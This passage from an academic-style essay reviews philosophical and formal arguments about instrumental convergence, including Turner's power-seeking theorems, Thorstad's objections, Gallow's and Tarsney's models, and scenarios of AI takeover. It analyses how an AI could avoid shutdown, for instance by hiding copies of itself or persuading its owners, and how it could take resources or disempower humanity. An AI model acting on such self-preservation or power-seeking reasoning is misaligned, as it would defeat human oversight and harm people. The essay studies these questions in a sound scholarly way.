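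Thorstad attacks the support for the third and fourth steps. He doesn't dispute here that people could build such systems or would want to. People defend the third step, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, by saying that it is hard to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve. They defend the fourth, that some misaligned systems will seek power, by saying that power is useful for many different goals. Both defences establish at most Goal Realization, but the fifth step requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

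A system can be misaligned without having reason to disempower humanity. If it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, it would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough to give it such a reason. A system might treat disempowering humanity as far less bad than it is, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm to people. He accepts that training will sometimes produce unwanted goals that nobody notices, but argues that no known example comes close to either kind.

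Carlsmith now accepts part of the criticism. He wrote in 2024 that his earlier report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs facing a system that isn't all-powerful, although he had considered costs and benefits when he wrote it. He and Thorstad still disagree about how likely severe misalignment is, but they broadly agree that the usefulness of power doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would have reason to disempower humanity.

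A system whose only goal is unlimited capability is misaligned in both of the ways Thorstad describes. It gives no weight to human disempowerment, and there is always more capability to gain. Thorstad must therefore object that training is unlikely to produce such a system, not that the system would behave well.

### What it means to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin finds a gap in the claim that resources help with almost any goal. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. If you want to stay dry, you have a reason to open your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Sharadin argues that Bostrom therefore needs to explain what it means to promote a goal.

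Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only when compared with some particular alternative. On the obvious account, an act promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it, which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing can't be the baseline in every case. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it only if he does nothing more. Doing nothing is the best way for Artie to get the job, but it can't give him a better chance than doing nothing does. Sharadin also finds counterexamples to two other general baselines.

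A harmless claim can sound frightening when it leaves out the alternative. For almost any goal Brett might have, he is more likely to achieve it by eating people than by eating poison. So he has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but this should worry his neighbours only if he has no other options.

Sharadin applies the same reasoning to resources. Almost any agent would do better with enormous resources than with none, but an AI system will rarely face that choice, and people could prevent it by guaranteeing every system a basic income. The alarming claim, that almost any agent does better by pursuing enormous resources rather than moderate ones, is false for many goals. If all you want is a stick of gum from the corner shop, a million dollars makes you no more likely to get it than one dollar does, and if you want to be middle class, the million may make that harder.

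Another account of promotion, which doesn't use probabilities, holds that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, every grain it counts brings the world closer to what it wants. Buying a warehouse doesn't, even if the warehouse will be useful later. Someone could reply that buying the warehouse makes a complete count more likely, but Sharadin says this brings back probabilities and the need for a comparison.

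An open-ended goal, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, looks like a harder case for Sharadin, because an agent with such a goal can always use more resources. He answers that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. He also argues that even if having enormous resources would be better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be better, because the attempt is harder and can fail more disastrously.

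Sharadin's first answer is a fair objection to the general thesis, but it doesn't help with a system known to seek unlimited capability. That goal can never be fully achieved, so the system can't compare plans by their chances of achieving it. It would have to compare how much capability it expects from each plan, so the seizure calculation applies again. Sharadin's second answer then holds only if attempting a takeover is risky enough. His argument still shows that nobody can prove a takeover is rational by comparing it with having nothing.

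### When an AI's gain is humanity's loss

If an AI system seeks power and gets a lot of it, people don't automatically lose power as a result. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power to do things by becoming rich, while millions of healthier people gain it too. Instrumental convergence is mainly a claim about this kind of power, so it doesn't imply that humanity must end up with less.

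Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It isn't always bad for them. Basketball players, for example, agree to their coach's power over them and benefit from it. Bales calls illegitimate power over people "domination", and in that case one side's gain is always the other's loss. He adds two other ways in which people could lose power. In incapacitation, they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Of the three, disenfranchisement is the closest to humanity losing the ability to steer its own future.

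A powerful AI can leave people worse off in several ways. It might take resources they need, such as land for growing food, although it could also make more metal available to everybody by inventing a better way to mine it. It might change the shared environment. It might also control people to make them work for it or to stop them from interfering.

Controlling people makes sense only if the system's abilities fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker system couldn't control people, and a much stronger one may have nothing to gain from their labour or to fear from their anger. Some systems might pass through this zone as they improve, and perhaps control people only for a while. The zone also may not exist, because any system able to control humanity might already be too capable to need to.

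Taking resources doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, since a system can have reason to take land or energy from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it. But how much it takes depends on its goal. A system with a minute to advise someone on a single share trade has no use for the world's energy, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could use almost any amount. Bales thinks such broad goals make large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement much more plausible. Systems with modest goals could also do this kind of damage if there were enough of them.

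Unlimited capability is about as broad as a goal can be. Bales grants that if AI systems become radically more capable than people and seek power without limit, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, the case that they would disempower humanity is relatively strong. But he considers the evidence for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power without limit.

### Why indifference could be lethal

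MIRI argues that a superintelligence merely indifferent to people would take the resources they live on. Such a system could use the Earth as well as the rest of the solar system, which answers the common objection that it would have no reason to bother with the Earth when it had so much else. If the energy stored in plants and animals were worth more than the effort of collecting it, the system would gain by taking that as well as the sunlight. It could also kill people indirectly by building a shell around the Sun to capture its energy, which would cause the Earth to freeze.

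Killing everyone might also be an easier way to prevent a rival superintelligence than closely watching everybody on Earth, some of whom would try to evade the surveillance. This reason is weaker if the system is already so far ahead that it could easily stop any new rival, but it would still be competing with humans for resources.

Some people are reassured by how humans treat animals, since we haven't wiped out cows. The MIRI side answers that we keep cows because we can't yet make anything better out of the same materials. After cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones are kept because people like them. Humans could stop being useful to a superintelligence in the same way.

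This argument assumes that the system is completely indifferent to people. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system could leave us our share and give up very little of the Sun's energy. Even slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them, and some researchers who consider an AI takeover quite likely think a takeover might well leave most people alive. But the system would have to care about actual people, because one that only liked something about humans might prefer to replace them with creatures that had more of it.

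A system that cares only about its own capability has no such concern, and it could use even a billionth of the Sun's light. It would spare people only if killing them would hurt its capability more than help it. A system that had picked up a mixture of motives from human writing might be quite different, which is one reason the details of a system's goals matter.

### Trade and coexistence

An AI system that wanted what people have could also trade for it. Bales points out that countries often benefit from one another's labour through trade, because war harms even the winner. Trade can also make war less likely, since fighting would lose both sides business. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from other AI systems under human control, so even a purely selfish system might prefer to trade.

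A reader of Carlsmith's 2024 post goes further and argues that a takeover could be easy and still not worth it. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its services and buy a huge number of them. If it was already doing very well by lawful means, taking over might gain it too little to justify the trouble. The reader also objects that the usual argument would apply to people too, yet most people don't share one another's values and don't constantly try to conquer one another.

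The comparison is less comforting if one side is much stronger. Cappelen and colleagues agree that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, but note that countries deter one another because each can do the other serious damage. It isn't clear that humanity could do the same to vastly more powerful AI systems. The case for trade is therefore strongest while AI systems still depend on people, or while several systems of similar strength keep one another in check.

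A takeover is also worth less to each AI when several have to share the gains. If five equally powerful AIs needed one another's help and each expected a fifth of the value, control would be worth 20 to each instead of 100. None would give up a permitted route worth 76 to take over, even if success were certain.

Cappelen and colleagues compare one superintelligence with many, using a simple model in which each has a 40% chance of sharing human values. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of surviving. If there are many, about 40% of them should be on humanity's side, and if they all bargain with one another, humanity should end up with roughly 40% of the resources. Anyone who dislikes risk would choose the guaranteed share. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, that hostile ones might be able to destroy humanity easily even with friendly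 ones around, and that the friendly ones might be weaker because making them safe had limited their abilities.

An AI civilisation could also leave people the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. Bales suggests it might do this because it cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons so destructive that the Earth wasn't worth fighting for. People could still run their own affairs and live well, but they would have no say over nearly everything else in the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment.

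Peaceful dealings don't guarantee that people stay in charge, even on Earth. Another reader of Carlsmith's post imagines AI systems inventing an ideology so persuasive that people willingly submit to them. Systems could also earn a growing share of the world's wealth and use it to influence laws. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI becomes harder to remove the more widely the economy uses it. Carlsmith likewise thinks a takeover might begin with a system that at first seeks only a little more freedom or a few more resources, rather than one that aims to rule the world. In that case, what the system is permitted to do could itself disempower humanity, without the system ever having to decide that seizing power was worth the risk.

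## Theorems about keeping options open

Whether seizing power would help a superintelligence depends on its goals, which nobody knows in advance. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove that, for most possible goals, it is better to keep options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. Their theorems are about simplified worlds, the simplest of which can be worked out by hand.

Suppose an agent can shut down or go to a library, a garden or a workshop, and its choice is permanent. The reward for each of the four options is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Each option is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that picks the best one shuts down 25% of the time. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would shut down only 1% of the time.

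Nothing in this example makes shutdown unpleasant. It usually loses because it is one ending competing with several others.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the theorems use a standard model called a Markov decision process. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, like the screen in Pac-Man. At each step the agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that action and the current state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much total reward as possible.

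Later rewards usually count for less in the total. With a discount rate γ (gamma) of 0.5, a reward one step away is worth half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Patience can change the best action. Suppose the agent must first choose between shutting down and entering a corridor, which has its own random reward and leads to the library, the garden and the workshop. An agent that cares only about the next step compares shutdown with the corridor and picks each half the time. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it enters the corridor 75% of the time.

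### Power as average achievable value

The best-known theorems come from the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his co-authors. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They write *V\*(s, γ)* for the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn starting from state *s*, and define the power of that state as

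POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\*(s, γ)* − *R(s)*]

The E stands for an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the present state, because the agent is already in that state and can't change that. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of *n* rewards is on average *n*/(*n* + 1). An agent that has shut down has only one future, so its power is 1/2. An agent in the corridor can still choose among three endings, so its power is 3/4. An action "seeks power" compared with another if it leads to states with more power on average. Entering the corridor therefore seeks power compared with shutting down, even though the agent gains only a choice of endings there.

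This definition of power is unusually broad because it assumes that the agent can always find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They also offer a version of the formula that counts only the policies an agent knows about.

### What "most reward functions" means

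Real goals aren't random draws, so a theorem about random rewards might not apply to them. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with any reward function and counting its relabellings, the different ways to assign its rewards to the states. If the four endings have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. That is again a quarter, but without any assumption about which rewards are likely.

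A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one you start with, at least as many of its relabellings support the claim as contradict it. "Most" can therefore include an even split, but Turner and colleagues also give conditions under which the split is uneven for at least some reward functions.

Their two central results, in plain words, are:

- **More options give more power.** If the futures available from state A include a copy of the futures available from state B, A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions.
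- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If going right opens up a region that contains a copy of the region on the left, and the agent can't reach either region any other way, then going right is at least as often optimal as going left.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function favours going left, exchanging the reward of each state on the left with that of its copy on the right produces a reward function that favours going right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour going left cannot outnumber those that favour going right.

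To apply this to shutdown, Turner and colleagues consider an agent so patient that it cares only about its long-run average reward. For any given state, most reward functions make it best for such an agent to end up somewhere else. The agent can still pass through that state, as a robot might stand idle for a while, unless the state is shutdown, which it can't leave. If its best final state is anywhere else, it therefore has to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, a ghost sends the player to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes available.

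### Where the proof stops

Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that always act optimally in a finite world they can see completely. They caution that real tasks rarely meet these conditions, and that they have not proved a superintelligence would seek power.

Even in their model, the action that gains more power isn't always the best one. In one example, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a power of 2/3. But north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because for most goals getting the extra power is a detour. Turner gives an everyday example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theorems. Someone who has to get to a random place on Earth will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, but not if they own a private jet that can fly from anywhere.

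The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expect that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. They say they don't yet formally understand whether or when seeking power would disempower others. In the theorems, people appear only as part of the environment, if at all.

An earlier model, presented by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015), does include resources. Thorstad explains it in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The agent divides its resources among several regions of the universe and adds up how well things go in each. If it doesn't care what happens in a region and could use that region's resources to do better elsewhere, it takes them. It also takes resources from a region it cares about if the gain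 elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

In the paper's illustration, every region contains the same number of bits, which are like small batteries. The agent can permanently use up a charged bit in one region to recharge an empty one in another. Suppose it values a charged bit at 0.9 in the region where people live and at 1 in another region. Each exchange gains the agent 0.1, so it will use up every charged bit in the human region if the other region has enough empty bits to recharge. An agent can therefore care about people nearly as much as about something else and still leave them with no resources.

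Thorstad replies that the designers choose those values in the model. If they gave the human region the highest value, resources would flow into it. He also finds the result unsurprising when the agent doesn't care about people at all, and compares this to how he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The result would apply to a system that wanted only unlimited capability, because such a system would give the human region no value.

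### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the agent be retargetable, meaning that people could redirect it from one kind of outcome to another by changing a setting, such as what it values.

Suppose Pac-Man values death at 10, a cherry at 5 and an apple at 0, so he walks into the ghost. Swapping death's value with either fruit's would make him stay alive. Every set of values that leads him to die therefore has two variants that lead him to survive. The same counting argument applies to many agents that are far from optimal, including one that picks an outcome at random. The random agent escapes the ghost two times in three without wanting anything, so an agent may tend to "seek power" in this sense without trying to gain it.

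The theorem wouldn't apply to a machine that always chose death, whatever its settings, because that machine would not be retargetable. It also wouldn't apply to a system that accepted shutdown whatever else it valued. Turner and Tadepalli list this kind of exception, along with systems whose goals match human interests.

They speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable systems. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it go anywhere else. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the rewards are. On this view, part of the reason early systems don't resist shutdown is that they can't.

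In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what happens once training has ruled out some goals. They consider every goal that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

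Suppose a trained agent in a new situation can shut down or continue, and by continuing it could reach nine other states that it can keep returning to. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those nine states produces a goal that makes continuing better. None of these states came up in training, so all nine altered goals fit the training as well as the original did. Therefore, at least nine out of ten of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown. With *n* such states, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

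This comes closer to real systems, but Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that they assume a lot. They assume that the agent is patient and has learned a goal at all, that training picks that goal at random from all those that fit, and that the agent cannot reach any state it saw in training from the new situation. A language model asked to shut down has probably read many stories and arguments about shutting down machines, so its situation is not new in that way.

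Turner has become sceptical about applying this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that rewards adjust a network during training, but the resulting network need not be trying to get reward. The best policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what a system trained on it will do.

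Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, goes further and finds too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without being prompted towards large-scale tasks. He is still concerned about people deliberately building autonomous agents. A superintelligence told to improve itself has arguably been given a large-scale task, so his conclusion may not apply to it.

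### Avoiding shutdown is not taking over

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support the argument for catastrophe. He says the argument needs the premise of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit (power-seeking that would permanently disempower humanity), whereas the theorems by Turner and colleagues are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance enters the argument only later, to explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them.

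He adds that power in Turner's sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent could seek it to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. A wish to keep options open also doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

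The best reply is that avoiding shutdown can itself be a motive for taking power, since people control the switch. Thorstad grants that the theorems would support the catastrophic claim if agents saw full disempowerment as necessary for preventing shutdown. But it may not be necessary, because a system could hide a copy of itself or persuade its owners that it was too useful to lose. Predicting which method it would choose requires comparing what each would take and how likely each is to succeed, and the theorems don't include that information.

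### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the danger would be easy to fix if the theorems were a good guide to it. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave. In each state, the agent might just count a different number of sheep.

In the example with a library, a garden and a workshop, suppose Dreamland has 97 states. If all 100 endings get random rewards, the best one is in Dreamland 97% of the time. By the reasoning that made most agents avoid shutdown, most agents would now go to Dreamland and stay there. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be a simple way to make AI systems safe. The defender could instead say that a clever agent would see that all those states are much the same and would treat Dreamland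 like shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer but thinks it undermines the original argument, because if adding 96 states to shutdown makes no difference to an agent, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

Defenders can answer by counting differences that matter for goals, instead of counting states. Whether an agent has counted 40 sheep or 41 would matter for very few goals, but whether the world has more factories, medicines or computers matters for many. Turner and Tadepalli already do something like this in part of their work on Montezuma's Revenge, where they let rewards depend on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player has, and then relabel the values of those items. Adding a million empty rooms to the game wouldn't change that count.

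This seems to me the right repair of the intuition, but it comes at a price.

Someone now has to decide which differences matter, and that requires assumptions about which goals an AI system is likely to have. Turner and colleagues had hoped to avoid such assumptions.

### Relabelled values

Thorstad's deepest objection is that relabelling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He uses an eight-state world from Turner and colleagues' paper. From the starting point, the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can't come back out. The table shows three ways to assign the same eight values to the states.

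| Values | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Relabelled | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Go right |
| Relabelled | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Go left |

There are 1,680 ways to assign these values. For a very patient agent, shutting down is the single best choice in 321 of them (19%), ties for best in 149 (9%), and is worse than staying on in the other 1,210 (72%). Turner and colleagues are therefore right that most assignments favour staying on, but this agent has the values in the top row, under which it shuts down.

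The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other sets of values. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he didn't avoid that by luck, because his upbringing had a lot to do with it. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra crime adds relabellings in which he does something terrible, but the extra options hardly make him more likely to do something terrible. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligence with imperfect training could still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

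Krakovna and Kramar's theorem provides the best available answer. Thorstad's upbringing taught him how to treat old ladies, or at least people much like them, but training can't cover everything a superintelligence might do. Where training doesn't settle a system's values, swapping them around changes nothing that developers could have observed. Good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence about how the system would respond to a shutdown it could prevent.

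That answer shows that the values could vary, but not that every variation is equally likely. Counting has given bad predictions about neural networks before. Vastly more functions fit a network's training examples and fail on new ones than get both right, so a simple count would predict that networks almost never generalise. In practice they often do. The way a network learns heavily favours some functions over others, and it may favour some goals just as heavily. The favoured goal can be the wrong one, as with the CoinRun agent, but researchers discovered that through an experiment in which they moved the coin rather than by counting goals.

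### One instruction instead of every goal

Counting over all reward functions is even less informative when people already know something about the goal. Suppose "improve yourself" means that the program now running should become as capable as possible. Shutdown might then score 0, tuning its code 5, getting better chips 10 and seizing a data centre 20. Six of the 24 ways to assign these scores to the four outcomes give shutdown the top score, but none of them fits this goal, because a program that has been switched off for good can't be the most improved one. The goal alone is enough to show that shutdown is the worst of the four outcomes, without a theorem.

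If the instruction means serving the user better, and the user wants the system off, shutdown may be the best outcome. Counting relabellings gives shutdown a 25% share in this case too. The count can't distinguish the two readings because it leaves out which outcome has which score.

Counting goals looks more useful if nobody can tell how training will fill the gaps in the instruction, though giving every goal equal weight is only a guess about how likely training is to produce each one. Clark, who relies on the theorems, reads them as describing tendencies across many goals, not facts about any particular agent. Tarsney thinks such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of nearly absolute power, which a superintelligence might have. Even so, a developer would learn more about whether a particular system would accept shutdown from how it was trained, and from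 tests in unfamiliar situations, than from the share of all possible goals that favour staying on.

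## What can be predicted about an agent with unknown desires

Turner and colleagues' theorems require a fixed map of states and a goal that adds up rewards over time. Without that framework, the philosophers Gallow and Tarsney each work out which acts a superintelligence would probably choose if it maximises expected utility and nobody knows its desires. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false, and Tarsney concludes that it contains an important truth, although their proofs don't contradict each other.

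### Desires drawn at random

Gallow uses "world" to mean a complete way for things to turn out, including all of history. The agent's desires give every world a number, which is higher the better that world would satisfy them. He draws these numbers at random under three main conditions:

- No world has a higher expected score than any other.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
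- Learning the scores of some worlds gives no clue to the scores of the rest.

He accepts that a system trained for a task may well come to want to do that task. But he grants for the sake of argument that the agent's desires are drawn at random, because the orthogonality thesis seems to give no reason to expect one desire rather than another.

Predictions also depend on how much detail a world includes. In a small-world decision, the description of a world leaves out which act the agent chose, so two acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, the description includes the act, so the agent can also care about how it reached an outcome. Suppose a system that calculates digits of pi could pause to turn humanity's atoms into computers. If its desires concern only the final number of digits, the pause may be worthwhile. In a grand-world decision, it might also dislike pausing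 its calculations.

This difference affects which acts an agent can prefer. Suppose one act guarantees a library, another guarantees a garden, and a third tosses a coin between them. If an agent cares only about where it ends up, the coin toss is worth the average of the two guarantees to it, so it can't prefer the toss to both. An agent that also enjoys suspense could. Gallow mostly works with grand worlds, since real agents may have desires of this kind.

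### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow's central result is that an agent with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two acts as the second. This is because any set of desires that favours raiding a data centre over tuning code has a mirror image, in which each world's score is reflected about the average, so that a world 3 points above the average moves to 3 points below. The mirror-image desires favour tuning code, and under Gallow's conditions they are just as likely as the originals. The same argument applies to the choice between staying switched on and shutting down.

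With three or more acts, the odds can be unequal, but Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. An act comes close to it if its consequences are so unpredictable that its expected utility is always near the average. With three acts, if the other two each have an even chance of falling below average, both do so a quarter of the time, and the unpredictable act is then the best. With ten acts, the minimum is only about 0.2%, which rules out little more than a probability of zero.

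Unpredictable acts therefore tend to do worse than predictable ones, at least if every world's score comes from the same bell curve. The spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to

√(Σ P(*W*)²)

where P(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a fair coin toss between two worlds, and 0.1 for an act that spreads its chances evenly over 100 worlds. An act that could lead to many worlds averages their scores, so highs and lows partly cancel out. A certain act is more likely to come out very good or very bad, and only the very good ones need to win. If one act has a certain result and two others each toss a coin between two worlds, the certain act is best 36.6% of the time and each of the others 31.7%.

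### Choices that lead to more choices

Power is mostly useful for what an agent can do later, so Gallow also studies decisions with several stages. In one game, Take or Wait, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes and the agent must take the fifth if it gets that far. The first prize has an even chance of beating any one of the others but only a 20% chance of being the best of all five, so the agent waits on the first day 80% of the time.

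Gallow finds this bias towards having more choices on two accounts of planning. A resolute agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and four of the five plans begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent bases its current choice on what it predicts it will choose at each later stage, so it compares the first prize with the best of the rest. Both agents wait equally often in this game, but the size of the bias may differ in other decisions.

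For similar reasons, a sophisticated agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will have to choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it changes its desires, only one world can result, but if it keeps them, it can pick the better of two. If its scores for these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three. This assumes that the agent judges the future by its present desires, which is the point at issue in the timing problem.

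A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own death. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most five rounds, there are six plans, from stopping immediately to playing every round. An agent equally likely to choose any of these plans would play the first round 83% of the time and survive the game about 67% of the time.

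The example works because the safe option is also the one that ends the game. Usually, an agent that survives has more decisions ahead of it than one that doesn't, so the same bias would favour survival. Gallow allows for this. His game is more like a choice between permanent storage on a secure server and a risky job in which the agent keeps facing new decisions.

### More likely is not the same as likely

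Gallow calls an act convergent if it has a better than 1-in-*n* chance of being chosen from *n* acts. That chance can still be very small. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

He also finds it unclear whether these biases would make a superintelligence more likely to exterminate humanity. The world might be more predictable without people, but a plan to get rid of them could leave a lot to chance because it would depend on how they responded. The bias towards more choices could favour removing people, since they might switch the system off, or keeping them, since they might give it decisions to make. The bias towards keeping its desires is more worrying because the system might resist being shut down for changes, though people could still be useful to it in other ways.

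The bias against leaving things to chance may even give an agent with random desires a slight bias against improving itself, contrary to Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks that enhancing its mind would, if anything, leave more to chance, because the agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is cleverer.

### Many good plans with the same first step

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, presented an earlier version of these results in June 2023. A reader objected that Gallow's models included no acts like gaining technology or resources, which put an agent in a better position for later. The reader expected most agents with random desires to begin a long game with such acts and use the extra control afterwards. Gallow replied that two of his biases would work against each other. If better technology leads to more choices, more plans begin with acquiring it, so it is a more likely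 first step. But those plans are also somewhat less predictable, so they are less likely to be best. He had no idea which bias would be stronger, but he was confident that, given any two complete plans, random desires favour each equally often.

The reader answered that to predict what the agent will do first, we need to know how often its best plan starts with a given action. We can't learn this by comparing whole plans in pairs. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires favour each plan over the other equally often, but nearly all of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. The reader also suggested removing both of Gallow's biases by imagining a predictable world where better technology makes each later change ten times larger but leaves the number of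 available actions the same.

Whether technology still has an advantage in that world depends on how the agent's desires are related. If every complete history has an independent random score, technology has no advantage. Each first step leads to the same number of histories, so each is equally likely to begin the best one.

Larger changes become useful if the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose it starts at 0 on a line and wants to finish as close as possible to a target placed at random between −100 and 100. It can take ten steps of up to 1 unit each, or spend the first step getting an engine and then take nine steps of up to 10 units. The engine gets it closer to any target more than 10 units away, which is 90% of the targets, and makes no difference for the rest.

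Another reader made this criticism, arguing that agents probably value similar worlds similarly. Under Gallow's conditions, knowing that a system loves a world with a billion paperclips doesn't help us predict how it values a world with a billion and one. This is a serious weakness, because the orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal but doesn't imply that goals have no pattern. Gallow told a different critic that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what the right one would be. The reader who objected to independence thought the only non-arbitrary choice was the distribution that real training produces, but nobody yet knows what that is for a superintelligence.

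### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney's random agent only has to meet three conditions: swapping scores between outcomes doesn't change how probable a pattern of scores is, no pattern is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that the scores are independent. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

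If there are only three outcomes, every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one outcome for certain, and the centre gives all three an equal chance. Moving towards a corner makes that corner's outcome more likely. The lotteries available to the agent form a patch of the triangle, and the agent picks the point in the patch with the highest expected utility.

Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position. Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strict if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. He then proves what follows from four ways of comparing power.

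| What the more powerful patch contains | Strongest convergence guaranteed |
|---|---|
| The whole of the smaller patch, and more | Strict |
| The smaller patch, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of the smaller patch after some outcomes swap places | Weak |
| Such a copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

An agent with the larger patch never does worse, because it can still choose any lottery in the smaller one. If the larger patch extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent always does better, because it can start from its favourite lottery in the smaller patch and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money, energy and computing power give an agent this advantage if they help with every possible goal, though Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

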